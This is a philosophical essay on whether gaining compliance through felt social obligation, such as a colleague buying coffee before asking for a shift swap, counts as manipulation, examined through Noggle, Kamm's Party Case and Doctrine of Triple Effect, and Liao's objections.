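# Whether influence that relies on felt social obligation is manipulative

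## The question and the terms it needs

People often agree to things because saying no would feel ungrateful, rude or unkind. A man who accepted a lift last week helps the driver move house this week, and a shopper who has eaten three free samples buys the cheese. Philosophers disagree about whether getting one's way like this is manipulation and, if so, whether it is wrong. The dispute is part of a wider literature on manipulation. Until recently, philosophers seldom studied manipulation for its own sake and discussed it mainly where consent mattered, as in medical ethics.

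A small case is enough to show what they disagree about. Ana and Ben work in the same shop. Ana buys Ben coffee every day for a week, then asks him to take her Saturday shift. He would rather not, but he agrees because he would feel bad refusing. The story has four versions, which differ in what Ana is up to:

1. Ana was being kind. She had no thought of a return when she bought the coffee.
2. Ana likes their coffees together, and that is what she buys them for. But she would not pay for them unless she expected Ben to feel he owed her.
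3. Ana buys the coffee so that Ben will feel he owes her.
4. Ana buys the coffee so that Ben will feel he owes her, and she reminds him of it when she asks about Saturday.

Unless Ana reminds him, Ben drinks the same coffee, feels the same reluctance to refuse and loses the same Saturday whatever her reasons were. Anyone who judges kind Ana and scheming Ana differently therefore has to point to a difference in Ana, while someone who thinks only the effect on Ben counts has to judge them alike. The second version is harder to classify because Ana neither ignores Ben's sense of debt nor sets out to produce it. It resembles the philosopher Frances Kamm's case of a host who counts on her guests feeling indebted.

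The four versions also assume that Ana knows her own intentions, but real people may not know theirs. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. In *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle finds it plausible that Joan's presents are a manipulative attempt to make her relatives feel guilty, and that she does not consciously intend this. If he is right, Ana could sincerely say that she was only being kind and be wrong. Philosophers who think manipulation requires conscious intention can reply that Joan does not manipulate anyone.

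### What Ben feels and what he owes

Felt obligation is a person's sense that they owe someone something in return, or cannot decently refuse them, whether or not that is true. The feeling and the debt can each exist without the other. A man who borrowed fifty pounds and forgot about it owes money but feels no obligation. A passenger whose neighbour asks to swap seats may feel unable to say no, though he has taken nothing from her. Ben could easily owe Ana something, but less than he feels he does. Perhaps he owes her a few coffees but feels he owes her a Saturday.

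Much of the feeling of social obligation comes from the norm of reciprocity, the social expectation that people repay benefits with benefits. Under this norm, people should help, and not injure, those who have helped them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Reciprocity, Norm of*, the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner was the first to propose, in 1960, that the norm is universal. He argued that almost all societies follow some form of it and exempt only the very young, the sick and the old.

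The norm is vague about how large the return should be and when it is due, which helps Ana. Five coffees are worth much less than a day's work, but there is no agreed rate of exchange, and Ben would look petty if he tried to work one out.

Two other norms can make Ben feel the same way without any coffee. One is politeness. In many workplaces a flat no to a modest request sounds rude, so people soften it, invent an excuse or give in. The other is the expectation that people do not let each other down. It is closely related to the norm of social commitment listed in *Reciprocity, Norm of*, the shared view that people should honour their agreements and obligations. If Ben once told Ana that he was usually free at weekends, she may be relying on him, and he may feel that he half promised. Ben can therefore agree to Ana's Saturday request out of discomfort even if she is kind, and nobody can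 tell from his yes how much the coffee influenced him.

### Between persuasion and coercion

Philosophers usually explain manipulation by contrasting it with rational persuasion and coercion, which are better understood. Rational persuasion is influence that works by giving the target (the person being influenced) what the speaker takes to be good reasons. Ana would be persuading Ben if she pointed out that the Saturday shift pays extra and that he has been asking for more hours. Coercion is getting someone to act by a threat that leaves them no reasonable alternative. Ana would be coercing Ben if she threatened to have him sacked unless he took the shift, and he could not afford to lose the job. Philosophers usually hold that manipulation is neither of these, but they disagree about its exact definition.

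Noggle opens his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with an example of this middle ground. Irving wants Tonya to do something other than what she plans. He has tried giving her reasons and failed, and he is unwilling to use force or coercive threats. Noggle lists ten things Irving might try. He could charm Tonya into wanting to please him, make her feel guilty about her preference (a guilt trip), convince her that her friends will scorn her (peer pressure), or nag her. He could let her know that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship if she refuses (emotional blackmail), or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his (gaslighting). He could also exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, stir up an emotion that makes it seem more appropriate than it is, play on her fears, or make her feel bad about herself.

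An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* also listed a case in which Irving does Tonya a small favour before he asks, so that she feels obligated to comply. Ana uses the same tactic when she buys the coffee to put Ben in her debt. The wording does not obviously cover the case where Ana merely counts on Ben feeling indebted, because there she does not do the favour to make him feel that way.

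Noggle offers the list as a sample of what people ordinarily call manipulation, and he expects some readers to reject some of the examples. He also suggests that if Tonya plans to do something seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulative. Similarly, if Ben had promised to cover Saturday and then tried to back out, a reminder from Ana could look more like holding him to his word than manipulation.

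Not all influence that falls between persuasion and coercion is manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a job interview influences the interviewer without giving much of a reason, since one good suit is poor evidence of what a person is like from day to day, but Noggle thinks it would be odd to call that manipulative. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that a definition of manipulation as influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion depends on those two concepts, which philosophers do not understand very well either. So the fact that Ana neither argues with Ben nor threatens him does not settle whether she is manipulating him.

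### Two questions, and degrees of wrong

Anyone judging Ana's case has to answer two questions, which Noggle calls the identification question and the evaluation question. The identification question is which influences are manipulative and what makes them so. The evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong and why. Proposed reasons include harm to the target, damage to their autonomy (roughly, their capacity to run their own life), and the idea that a manipulator operates a person as one might operate a machine.

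Judging separately whether an act is manipulative and whether it is wrong allows combinations that ordinary speech tends to hide. One observer might hold that Ana manipulates Ben but does no harm, since colleagues do this all the time. Another might hold that she does not manipulate him but still behaves shabbily, because she pretends to give a present when she expects something in return. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence would rule out the first view, which is one reason few philosophers define it that way. Noggle reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Allen Wood argues the word is more useful in moral argument if it picks out facts about a situation, which can then count as grounds for condemning it.

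The answers still constrain each other. Suppose someone says that manipulation is all influence other than persuasion and coercion, and also that manipulation is always wrong. Then wearing a suit to an interview is wrong, and so is every other influence except rational persuasion. Few people would accept that, and anyone who doesn't must reject one of the two claims.

Philosophers usually give up the second claim and settle for a weaker one, that manipulation is pro tanto wrong. This means it is wrong in one respect, so there is always a reason against it, but other reasons may outweigh that one. In Noggle's example, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in the city, and Irving is an interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, Irving may still be justified because he saves lives. But if he could get the location just as fast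 by a decent method, he ought to prefer that.

An act is presumptively wrong if it is wrong except where something defeats the presumption or outweighs the wrong. If the presumption is defeated, there is no wrong to outweigh, so the agent has no moral reason to look for another method. For example, a footballer who sends the goalkeeper the wrong way has nothing to make up for. Marcia Baron combines the two ideas by arguing that some manipulation, as in games and drama, is not wrong at all, while the rest is pro tanto wrong and may or may not be justified in the end. Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad.

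The difference matters in everyday cases as well as in cases about bombs. Suppose Ana needs Saturday because her father is having an operation. If using Ben's sense of debt is pro tanto wrong, the operation may excuse it, but she still had a reason to tell him about her father and ask him directly. If it is only presumptively wrong and the operation defeats the presumption, she had no such reason, and the week of coffee was as acceptable as any other method.

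### Why felt obligation is a hard case

Definitions of manipulation tend to start from examples in which the target's thinking has plainly gone wrong. Iago plants false suspicions in Othello. A patient is more likely to choose an operation on hearing that 90% survive it than on hearing that 10% die, and may not know that the phrasing made a difference. Ben's case has little of this. He knows about the coffee and that Ana wants something, and he could explain to a friend in one sentence why he was working on Saturday.

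He need not believe anything false, either. Ana did buy the coffee, so her reminder is true. He is moved by the thought that he ought to do something for someone who has been good to him, a thought that moves decent people. It looks like a moral reason, and sometimes it is one. Bribes and subliminal messages don't appeal to anything that looks like a moral reason. Telling people to ignore this sense of obligation would be bad advice, because a person who never felt it would be a poor friend.

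These features are a problem for one influential definition. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, to manipulate someone is to influence their decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weak points in the way they decide. An influence is hidden if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. They start from the observation that people who discover they were manipulated feel played, because they see that they did not understand their own motives at the time. By contrast, people can take an influence they know about into account when they decide. The definition explains well why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, and it fits the example of the patient and the survival rate very well.

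It fits Ben's case badly, because felt obligation generally needs the favour to be visible. A coffee left anonymously on his desk would put him in nobody's debt, so Ana benefits from his knowing that she paid. When she reminds him, she strengthens the influence by drawing attention to it. Similarly, teenagers who pressure a friend to smoke do it openly, and the pressure would hardly work otherwise.

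Susser and colleagues anticipate the objection. They suspect that open guilting is usually a failed attempt at covert guilting, since they hold that, strictly speaking, manipulation succeeds only if the target is unaware of it. This may well be true of some guilt trips. A father who sighs down the phone about how quiet the house is would probably deny that he was trying to get a visit. But Ana's reminder is not a failed attempt to hide anything, and it works on Ben although he sees what she is doing. Jongepier and Klenk make the same point with Anne Barnhill's example of a person who is clearly aware that someone is guilting them, but feels the guilt anyway and acts on it.

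They also set out several ways to defend the hidden-influence view. One is to reclassify open guilt trips as coercion, but that seems a stretch for Ben, who can refuse and face only a minute of awkwardness. Another is to require only that the manipulator meant the influence to be hidden. That covers the sighing father, but not Ana if she brings up the coffee herself. A third separates two ways of knowing, so that someone swept up in a good first date might know in the abstract that their companion is working on them, but not know it in another sense. Ben is not swept up in this way, and may be fully aware of the pressure as he agrees. A defender could still deny that Ana's open reminder is manipulation, and say that Ben simply acts on a bad reason.

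A more promising repair requires manipulators to hide their intentions rather than the influence itself. Radim Belohrad, whom Noggle quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This covers the version of Ana's case in which she buys coffee to create a debt and lets it pass for friendliness. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator's intentions be obscure and deniable, which also covers Ana, because she can say she was just buying someone a coffee. Noggle doubts that either version covers enough cases, because a teenager nagging for a new phone hides nothing and has nothing to deny.

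Ana's reminder raises a further difficulty for this repair. Mentioning the coffee makes her purpose plainer, so under the repaired definition she becomes less manipulative the more openly she presses Ben. Anyone who thinks the reminder makes matters worse has to find the fault in something other than secrecy. The main rival definitions place it either in a mistake that the manipulator gets the target to make or in the pressure she puts on him.

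## Kamm's distinction between counting on indebtedness and aiming at it

Sociable Ana is in much the same position as Kamm's host, because she buys the coffee for Ben's company but counts on his feeling that he owes her. Kamm argued that the host does not intend to make anyone feel indebted. The case appears in her book *Intricate Ethics* (2007), in a chapter that grew out of a 2000 paper, *The Doctrine of Triple Effect and Why a Rational Agent Need Not Intend the Means to His End*.

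In Kamm's Party Case, a host wants to give a party so that she and her friends can have fun. She foresees a big mess and would not give the party if she had to clean up by herself, but she expects her friends to feel indebted to her and therefore help, so she goes ahead. On Kamm's account, the host gives the party *because* her friends will feel indebted, since she would otherwise have called it off, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted or get them to clean. Kamm treats feeling indebted as bad for the guests, so the host's plan relies on something slightly bad happening to them.

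Liao, in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, gives the example of a host who does have that aim. He is running for the board of a country club and throws a party so that friends will feel indebted and vote for him. Scheming Ana does the same thing when she buys coffee to put Ben in her debt. Yet Liao's host and Kamm's host could send the same invitations and serve the same food.

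### What Kamm needed the distinction for

Kamm started from an older principle, the Doctrine of Double Effect. It holds that it is wrong to intend something bad, such as a person's death, even as a means to a greater good. But the doctrine sometimes allows a person to pursue a good end while foreseeing the same bad thing as a side effect, if the good is in proportion to the bad and there is no better way to achieve it.

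The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided he does not intend to kill him. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes a modern illustration from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Terror Bomber kills children as a means to victory. Strategic Bomber destroys a munitions plant and knows that this will kill the children, but their deaths do not help his plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a milder version of the principle, which better fits cases involving favours and coffee. On this version, a reason good enough to justify causing a harm as a side effect may not be good enough to justify causing it as a means.

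Double effect sorts effects into those a person intends and those she merely foresees, but Kamm thinks this leaves something out. A person intends an effect if it is her goal or a step towards her goal. She merely foresees it if she knows it will happen but it is no part of why she acts. The host neither intends nor merely foresees her friends' sense of debt, because she does not aim at it but would not act without it. Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect says, roughly, that a person may sometimes act because a lesser evil will happen, provided she doesn't aim at it and a greater good justifies it. This paraphrases a passage that Brand-Ballard quotes in a review of *Intricate Ethics*. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, notes that Thomas Hurka suggested the name and that Kamm herself raises several problems for the doctrine.

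Kamm needed the extra category to answer a puzzle from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track with one person on it. In Thomson's Loop Case, the side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley would still kill them if hitting the one person did not stop it. Whoever turns the trolley therefore seems to intend that it hit him, which double effect forbids. Yet Thomson thought turning it was permissible, as it is when the side track is a dead end, and asked what difference a bit of extra track could make. She concluded that philosophers should give up double effect. Otsuka reports that most moral philosophers who have given a view share her judgment about the case, though people who took an online test split about evenly on a similar one. Kamm answers that a bystander can turn the trolley because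 it will hit the one person, without turning it in order to hit him.

Kamm devised the distinction for the ethics of harm, not as a definition of manipulation, so applying it to Ana and Ben extends it beyond its original purpose. She uses the host as an everyday illustration in an argument about killing. Her argument comes closest to the subject of favours in her reply to the philosopher Warren Quinn. According to *Rethinking the Party Case* (2019), Quinn suggested a presumption against making use of other people in ways that will foreseeably harm them. Kamm used the host to argue that this presumption should apply only where the agent intends to involve those people.

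### Would she have done it anyway?

Kamm uses the Party Case as a counterexample to the counterfactual test, which holds that you intend an effect if you would not have acted without it. The host gives the party for fun, but she would cancel it if her friends would not feel indebted and help clean up. The test therefore implies that she intends them to feel indebted, while Kamm holds that she only counts on it. If Kamm's description is right, people can depend on an effect without aiming at it, and the test does not prove intention.

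Someone who thinks the host does aim at the indebtedness will not find this persuasive. Brand-Ballard complains that Kamm often expects readers to accept her intuitions about cases as fixed data, and this could look like an example. But Otsuka supports her with a reason that does not depend on a bare intuition. He says that the host does not throw the party to get her guests to clean up, because nobody does something in order to lessen the bad consequences of doing it. If she only wanted a clean kitchen, she would not throw a party. She also does not seem to throw it to make her friends feel indebted, if her only use for their sense of debt is to get the mess cleaned up.

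Kamm also argues against a more general principle, that a rational person who intends an end must intend whatever she believes is a necessary means to it. Elizabeth Anscombe had called it nonsense to pretend that you do not intend the means you take to your end. Kamm replies with the example of a builder who wants a house but cannot justify the expense of digging the hole for it. He then gets a contract to build flats on the plot next door, and the blasting there will unavoidably make a hole on the house plot too. He can now buy bricks for the house, relying on a hole that he did not intend to make.

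The builder would have done the blasting anyway, whereas the host would not have given the party if she had not expected help. He is more like a version of kind Ana who buys the coffee out of friendliness, realises later in the week that Ben feels he owes her, and plans her weekend accordingly.

### Three marks of intention

If the counterfactual test fails, we need another way to tell what a person intends. Kamm takes three marks of intention from Bratman. People who intend an outcome look for means to it, try another way if one fails, and rule out conflicting aims. According to Liao, Kamm applies these marks to the Loop Case and finds that someone who turns the trolley need not have any of them. The bystander does not look for ways to hit the one person, but only notices that turning the trolley will also hit him. If the trolley misses him, the bystander need not look for another way to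 hit him. The bystander could even consistently turn the trolley and then try to push him out of its path.

Kamm uses the Extra Push Case to support the claim about trying another way. Suppose that after someone turns the trolley, it will jump over the one person and continue around to the five unless it gets an extra push. The push isn't needed to turn the trolley away from the five, only to make it hit the one person, so anyone who gives the push intends to hit him. But people who turn the trolley need not be willing to push it, and Kamm takes this as a sign that they did not intend to hit him when they turned it.

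The same checks apply to the host. If she wanted her friends to feel indebted, she would have to decide how to make them feel that way. She might open a more expensive wine than anyone would notice and then mention the price, or say she had been cooking since Thursday. Kamm's host instead buys whatever will make the party fun.

Suppose that by midnight the guests are happy but don't feel indebted. A host who was aiming at indebtedness would try something else to produce it, perhaps a long sigh over the plates. The sigh would be an extra step taken for that purpose, since it adds nothing to anyone's fun. Kamm's host, who was only counting on indebtedness, wouldn't take that step. She may well ask for help with the dirty kitchen, but this doesn't show that she was aiming at indebtedness, since a plain request can work on friends who feel they owe her nothing.

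The test of whether an aim rules out conflicting aims fits Kamm's host less neatly than the trolley case. A host who wanted her friends to feel indebted could not sincerely try to talk them out of it, while Kamm's host can honestly tell them they owe her nothing. But if they believe her, she is left with a mess she would not have accepted at the start, which defeats her plan even though her aims don't contradict each other. In the trolley case, as Kamm points out, successfully rescuing the one person leaves the five no worse off than they were, and they have had some chance of being saved. Most hosts who count on help probably won't discourage it very hard, so their silence is poor evidence of whether they aim at indebtedness or only count on it.

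Liao objects that two of the marks are too demanding. Suppose that at a party your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray. Unlike him, you know that it contains nuts, to which he is deathly allergic. You had no plan to kill him until then, but you pass the tray. You did not look for means, because the opportunity turned up, and you may have no plan to try again if he decides not to eat. Liao says that you still clearly intend to kill him, which seems right.

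The marks are therefore better evidence that someone has an aim than that she lacks one. If Ana looks for ways to put Ben in her debt, she wants him in her debt. But an opportunist can want this without looking for ways to bring it about. Suppose the café gives Ana a second coffee by mistake, and she gives it to Ben purely so that he will owe her. She is aiming at the debt, even though she didn't look for a way to create it and won't try again tomorrow.

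### The party and the mess

Kamm also explains the distinction in terms of reasons. The host's primary reason for the party is the fun, which gave her the idea and would have been enough if no problem had come up. The mess is a defeater, meaning a fact that would make her reason insufficient. Her friends will feel indebted and help clean up, so their sense of debt, in Kamm's words, "defeats the defeaters of my primary reason". That gives the host a secondary reason to go ahead, but producing the sense of debt does not become her goal. Liao reads Kamm as holding that a person intends something if and only if it is her primary reason for acting.

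This account faces a problem in the trolley case, because Kamm has to say that the bystander's initial goal is to stop the trolley hitting the five *from the front*. In an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), *Frances Kamm*, she used this claim to distinguish the Loop Case from one in which someone pushes a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, where getting him onto the track is itself an intermediate goal. Liao finds it implausible that anyone would have such a goal, since being hit from behind is just as deadly. Pruss (2022), in *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa*, agrees and adds that there is no defeater to defeat, because with the one person on the track, the five are never in danger from behind.

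The host does not have these problems, because fun is worth having in itself and the mess is real. Liao accepts that it is plausible to say she did not throw the party to make her friends feel indebted, though he thinks the distinction fails for the trolley. Harrison Lee, a reader of Pruss's blog, suggested a variant in which Sam's friends feel so indebted that they never leave a mess. Sam still isn't throwing the party to make them feel indebted, because he cares about the feeling only because he is having a party. This dependence seems a better guide than the vocabulary of defeaters. If Kamm's host cancelled the party because of flu, she would have no further use for her friends' sense of debt, while the club candidate would still want the votes.

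Whether a host intends her friends to feel indebted can depend on how her goal is described. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) defends a distinction like Kamm's alongside a strict definition of intention. On that definition, a person intends an effect if it is her end, or if she believes it is part of the causal sequence that will result in her end. If the host's end is an evening of fun, the cleaning comes afterwards and her friends' sense of debt is not part of the sequence. If her end is fun *and* a clean flat by morning, their sense of debt is part of the sequence and she intends it. The first description is more natural for most parties, but people can abuse the freedom to choose between descriptions. Otsuka mentions a similar worry about double effect, that someone could claim to have intended only that a man be blown to bits and not that he be killed. Scheming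 Ana could similarly claim that she only wanted a free Saturday.

Kamm also answers the charge that the host takes advantage of her friends. She argues that the mess they make outweighs the fun, so if they didn't help clean up, the host would be worse off than if there had been no party. Their help only removes a burden they created, and does not make her better off than she would have been without them.

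This defence covers a host who counts on her guests to wash the dishes and clean the wine off the carpet, but not one who counts on them to feel so indebted that they also paint her fence. It doesn't cover the club candidate either, because his guests did not create his need for votes. The limit matters for Ana because coffee costs a few pounds and she wants a whole Saturday.

### A test for favours

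Kamm does not offer a checklist for everyday favours, but her argument suggests four things to find out about anyone who gains from another person's felt obligation:

1. What she did the favour for, and whether that would have been reason enough if it had cost her nothing.
2. Whether the target's felt obligation only covers the cost of the favour, or also gets her something else that she wants.
3. Whether she did anything that has no use except to make the target feel indebted.
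4. What she does if the target turns out not to feel indebted.

Kind Ana bought the coffee with no thought of a return, so at most she foresaw that Ben might feel he owed her. But we have to apply the test separately to buying the coffee and to asking about Saturday. By the time she asks, she may have noticed that he finds it hard to refuse her. If she asks him rather than someone else for that reason, she is counting on his felt obligation, even though she had no such motive when she bought the coffee.

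Scheming Ana aims at the debt as a means to getting her Saturday off. When she reminds Ben of the coffee, she takes a further step to strengthen his sense of debt. That would be true even if she had bought the coffee for some other reason, so the reminder is good evidence of what she wants when she asks, but weaker evidence of what she wanted when she bought it on Monday.

In *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, Kamm (2008) tries to distinguish refusing to act unless one achieves two goals from refusing to act unless something will defeat a bad effect of achieving one's single goal. Sociable Ana has the host's attitude only if hers is the second kind of refusal. Suppose she enjoys the company, minds the expense, and expects Ben to feel he should pay next week. She then has one goal, company, and his sense of debt only takes care of the expense. Suppose instead that she would not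 bother with the coffees unless they brought her both company and a colleague who will cover her shifts. Now she has two goals, and she buys the coffee partly to put Ben in her debt. In both cases, she would not pay unless she expected him to feel he owed her. The size of what she asks for is a clue to which case it is. If Ana was only counting on Ben to even things up, a request for his whole Saturday needs some other explanation.

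If she really has only the one goal, she will behave differently from scheming Ana when circumstances change:

| What happens | Sociable Ana | Scheming Ana |
|---|---|---|
| The café makes coffee free for staff | Goes on having coffee with Ben | Looks for a different favour, since free coffee creates little debt |
| Ben is too busy to join her | Has no reason to buy him one | Leaves one on his desk with her name on it |
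| Ben brings cake and says they are even | Is satisfied, because he has covered her costs | Buys him lunch to get ahead again |
| Ben turns out never to feel he owes anyone | Suggests they each pay for their own | Stops paying and loses interest in the coffee breaks |

Both women stop paying once they learn that Ben never feels indebted. The counterfactual test depends only on this fact, so it cannot distinguish between them. The difference is that only one of them still wants to have coffee with Ben.

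Ben may never see any of this, because the café may go on charging and he may never think of bringing cake. If scheming Ana is careful, she will drink the free coffee with him for a while to keep up appearances. If Ana has both goals, she will sometimes act like one woman in the table and sometimes like the other. She may also be wrong about her own motive, like Manne's Joan with her extravagant presents. Her behavior over a few months is better evidence than anything she says about herself, especially if circumstances have changed in that time.

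Even firm evidence of what Ana wants would not show whether she acts wrongly. *Who Turned the Trolley?* (Kamm 2013) describes a driver who turns a trolley away from five people only because he intends to kill his enemy on the other track. The example supports the view that intending a harm cannot by itself make an act impermissible, though it can affect the act's moral worth. If that is right, scheming Ana may be permitted to buy the coffee, and her aim changes how much credit she deserves for it. *Rethinking the Party Case* uses variants of the party, some impermissible and some in which the host does intend to involve her guests, to argue that the guests' independent rights are what matter. Even a host who only counts on her friends' sense of debt seems to Liao to be manipulating them.

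## Liao's objection that counting on it is already manipulation

Liao grants that Kamm's host may not be aiming at her friends' sense of debt, but he says she still seems to be manipulating them and taking advantage of their sense of social propriety, because she relies on their feelings and their work for her plan to succeed. They may well enjoy the party more than they mind the cleaning, and their enjoyment may be part of why she gives it. He still thinks it would be more respectful to ask them outright to help.

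Kamm argued that the friends' sense of debt only removes an obstacle to the fun. Liao asks whether we don't also use people when we rely on them to remove obstacles. Suppose a woman goes on holiday for the sea air, and can go only because her sister will feel too guilty to refuse to look after the dog. She isn't going in order to make her sister feel guilty, but her sister still spends a fortnight walking a dog out of guilt, and may not care whether the guilt was the purpose of the holiday or only what made it possible.

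Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation, which Noggle describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, partly supports Liao. Renzo thinks manipulators serve their own ends by using another person's capacity to act on reasons, and the host does rely on her friends' decency to get her kitchen cleaned. But Renzo also requires the manipulator to interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and guests who wash up after a party they enjoyed are arguably responding to their reasons well.

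The weak point in Liao's argument is an ambiguity in his wording. He says the host's plan depends on "knowingly doing something to induce feelings of indebtedness", which friends certainly should not do. If "to induce" means *in order to* induce, he contradicts his own concession that Kamm's host does nothing for that purpose. If it only means doing something that she knows will have that effect, it also describes anyone who cooks dinner for polite guests. So the fault must lie in the one thing that separates her from an ordinary host, which is that she would have cancelled if she hadn't expected her guests to feel indebted.

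### The two dinners

In Liao's Dinner Case, you want a good evening with a friend at a nice restaurant. It will be very expensive, and you would not arrange it if you expected to pay. But your friend is extremely wealthy and will be so happy to be invited that he will insist on paying. You arrange the dinner for the sake of the evening, not to get him to pay. Liao says you still seem to be taking advantage of your friend's wealth. Inviting him to take you out might have been more respectful, though less likely to work.

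Most readers will probably agree about the dinner, but it differs from the party in ways that matter. Kamm's host only gets help with a mess that her guests made, whereas the wealthy friend pays for your steak as well as his own. Hardly anyone would object if you would go only on condition that he paid for his own food. The invitation may also mislead him, because in many places people expect whoever suggests an expensive restaurant to pay or at least split the bill. The host's friends know from past parties that there will be a mess to clean up.

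The friend in the Dinner Case pays because he is happy, and nothing in the story suggests that he feels indebted. Liao's objection would therefore apply as much to someone who counts on a friend's affection as to someone who counts on a friend's sense of debt.

Liao uses Dinner Case II to answer Kamm's reply that people who turn the trolley do not treat the man on the track as available for their purposes, because they need not be willing to give the trolley an extra push into him. In this case, you have decided to take the bill when it comes. You won't do anything to get your friend to pay, such as remarking on the size of the bill, and if he insists on paying, you will at first refuse, so that he has every chance to change his mind. Remarking on the bill corresponds to the extra push, and refusing corresponds roughly to trying to get the man off the track. Liao says you may still be treating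 your friend as a walking chequebook, even though you accept some risk of paying yourself.

A lot depends on whether the refusal is sincere. If it is part of a polite struggle over the bill that both sides know how to end, it costs you nothing and makes you look generous. If you would really be content to pay, your friend has given you a present, and it is hard to say what you did to him beyond hoping for it. Liao says it is unclear whether you can treat someone as a mere means by acting mainly for a reason that would also benefit him, so he makes only the weaker claim that the manipulation still seems disrespectful.

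In his story of the mortal enemy and the tray of nuts, the enemy asked for the tray, so party manners require you to pass it, and you do nothing that a polite guest would not do. Hospitality can hide an aim too, and a host who never sighs over the plates may have wanted help with the washing-up all along. This makes aims hard to detect, but it does not show that Kamm's host has one.

Liao discusses the candidate for the country club board only in a footnote. If Liao's main objection succeeds, the candidate and Kamm's host both manipulate their friends. Liao does not say whether the candidate does anything worse than the host.

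### Friendship, and what it takes to justify using people

Kamm's defence is that the guests only remove a burden they created. Liao thinks this rests on a mistaken view of friendship, because friends often take on extra burdens for each other. On his view, a host who will have guests only if she ends up no worse off is not being much of a friend.

This may be true, but being ungenerous is different from manipulating people. A host who cancels because she can't face the mess alone is limiting what she will do for her friends, and friends are allowed limits. If friends gladly take on burdens for each other, she could also expect her guests to wash up without feeling indebted. Kamm's host looks calculating because she expects them to help out of a sense of debt, which is closer to how people deal with acquaintances.

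Liao could also take a milder position, which he draws from Quinn's view about using people. Kamm assumed that if the host counted as using her friends, Quinn would have to say that holding the party was wrong, and she thought this would show that his explanation was mistaken. Liao answers that Quinn may only have meant that harming people by using them takes more benefit to justify than doing them equal harm without using them. If so, the host can be using her friends and still be entitled to hold the party, since a good evening easily outweighs a slight feeling of obligation and half an hour of washing up. This is probably Liao's best position. It makes relying on the friends' sense of obligation pro tanto wrong, so the host always has some reason to ask openly instead.

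Quinn's version of double effect is also harder to evade by redescribing one's aim. McMahan's *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) explains that the traditional doctrine becomes limitlessly permissive if people intend only what is strictly necessary for their purposes. A host who wanted free labour could then say that she only wanted clean plates, but she would find it harder to deny that she meant to make use of her friends. But McMahan also criticises Quinn's version.

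Lawrence Masek defends Kamm's side in *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect*. He argues that the difference between intending an effect and being motivated by it matters morally, because whether an action is permissible depends partly on how it forms the agent's character. His position has an advantage over Kamm's method because it doesn't depend on intuitions about contrived cases. Applied to hosts, his argument might be that someone who sets out to make others feel indebted gets better at spotting what will do it, while someone who merely counts on help gets better at giving parties. Liao could reply that the second host also gets used to treating her friends' consciences as a resource. Thought experiments can't settle which habit does more damage, because that depends partly on how people actually develop.

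### Does it condemn every host who expects thanks?

As Liao states it, the objection applies to much of ordinary life. Most people don't cook for friends in order to be thanked, but they would stop if the friends never thanked them or invited them back. This is the attitude Liao criticises. Similarly, someone who asks a stranger for directions knows that the request will make the stranger feel it is rude to walk on, and counts on that feeling.

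Even his remedy relies on felt obligation. Suppose the host takes his advice and asks her friends at midnight to help clean up. They have eaten her food and drunk her wine, so refusing would feel worse now than at almost any other time. Her request would work partly because they feel indebted. If relying on that feeling is enough for manipulation, then asking openly is manipulation too. Few people would accept this, so reliance alone can't be what makes influence manipulative.

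An open request lets the guests know what the host wants and take it into account. This helps them most if she makes it in the invitation, before they have accepted anything from her. A narrower version of Liao's objection would therefore depend on whether the plan could still work if the host told the guests about it at the start.

Kamm's host would probably pass this test. She could write that she would love to have everyone over but can't face the mess alone, and ask them to stay and help. Most friends would still come, so she has nothing to hide and at worst should have mentioned it. The country-club candidate would have to write that he is giving a party so that his friends will feel they owe him their votes. Some might vote for him anyway, but probably not because of the party. The first dinner also does badly on this test, since Liao himself expects the honest invitation to be less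 likely to succeed. But you don't arrange that dinner in order to make your friend pay, so the test and Kamm's distinction can give different answers.

They can also differ in the other direction. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, imagines a party whose theme and aim is teaching reciprocity, so it can't work unless the guests feel indebted. He uses it to question Kamm's comparison between parties and trolleys. But if the invitation announces the theme, the host may also be aiming at indebtedness, and it is hard to see whom she manipulates.

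The test needs some exceptions. Announcing a surprise party would ruin it, though such parties rarely wrong anyone. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, an essay about manipulating people for their own good, suggests allowing a covert plan when there is good enough reason to presume the person would welcome it. Some harmless expectations also sound terrible when stated aloud. A host who announced that she stops inviting people who don't thank her would embarrass everyone, even the guests who were about to thank her. A plan should therefore fail the test only if the target would have a reason to object to it.

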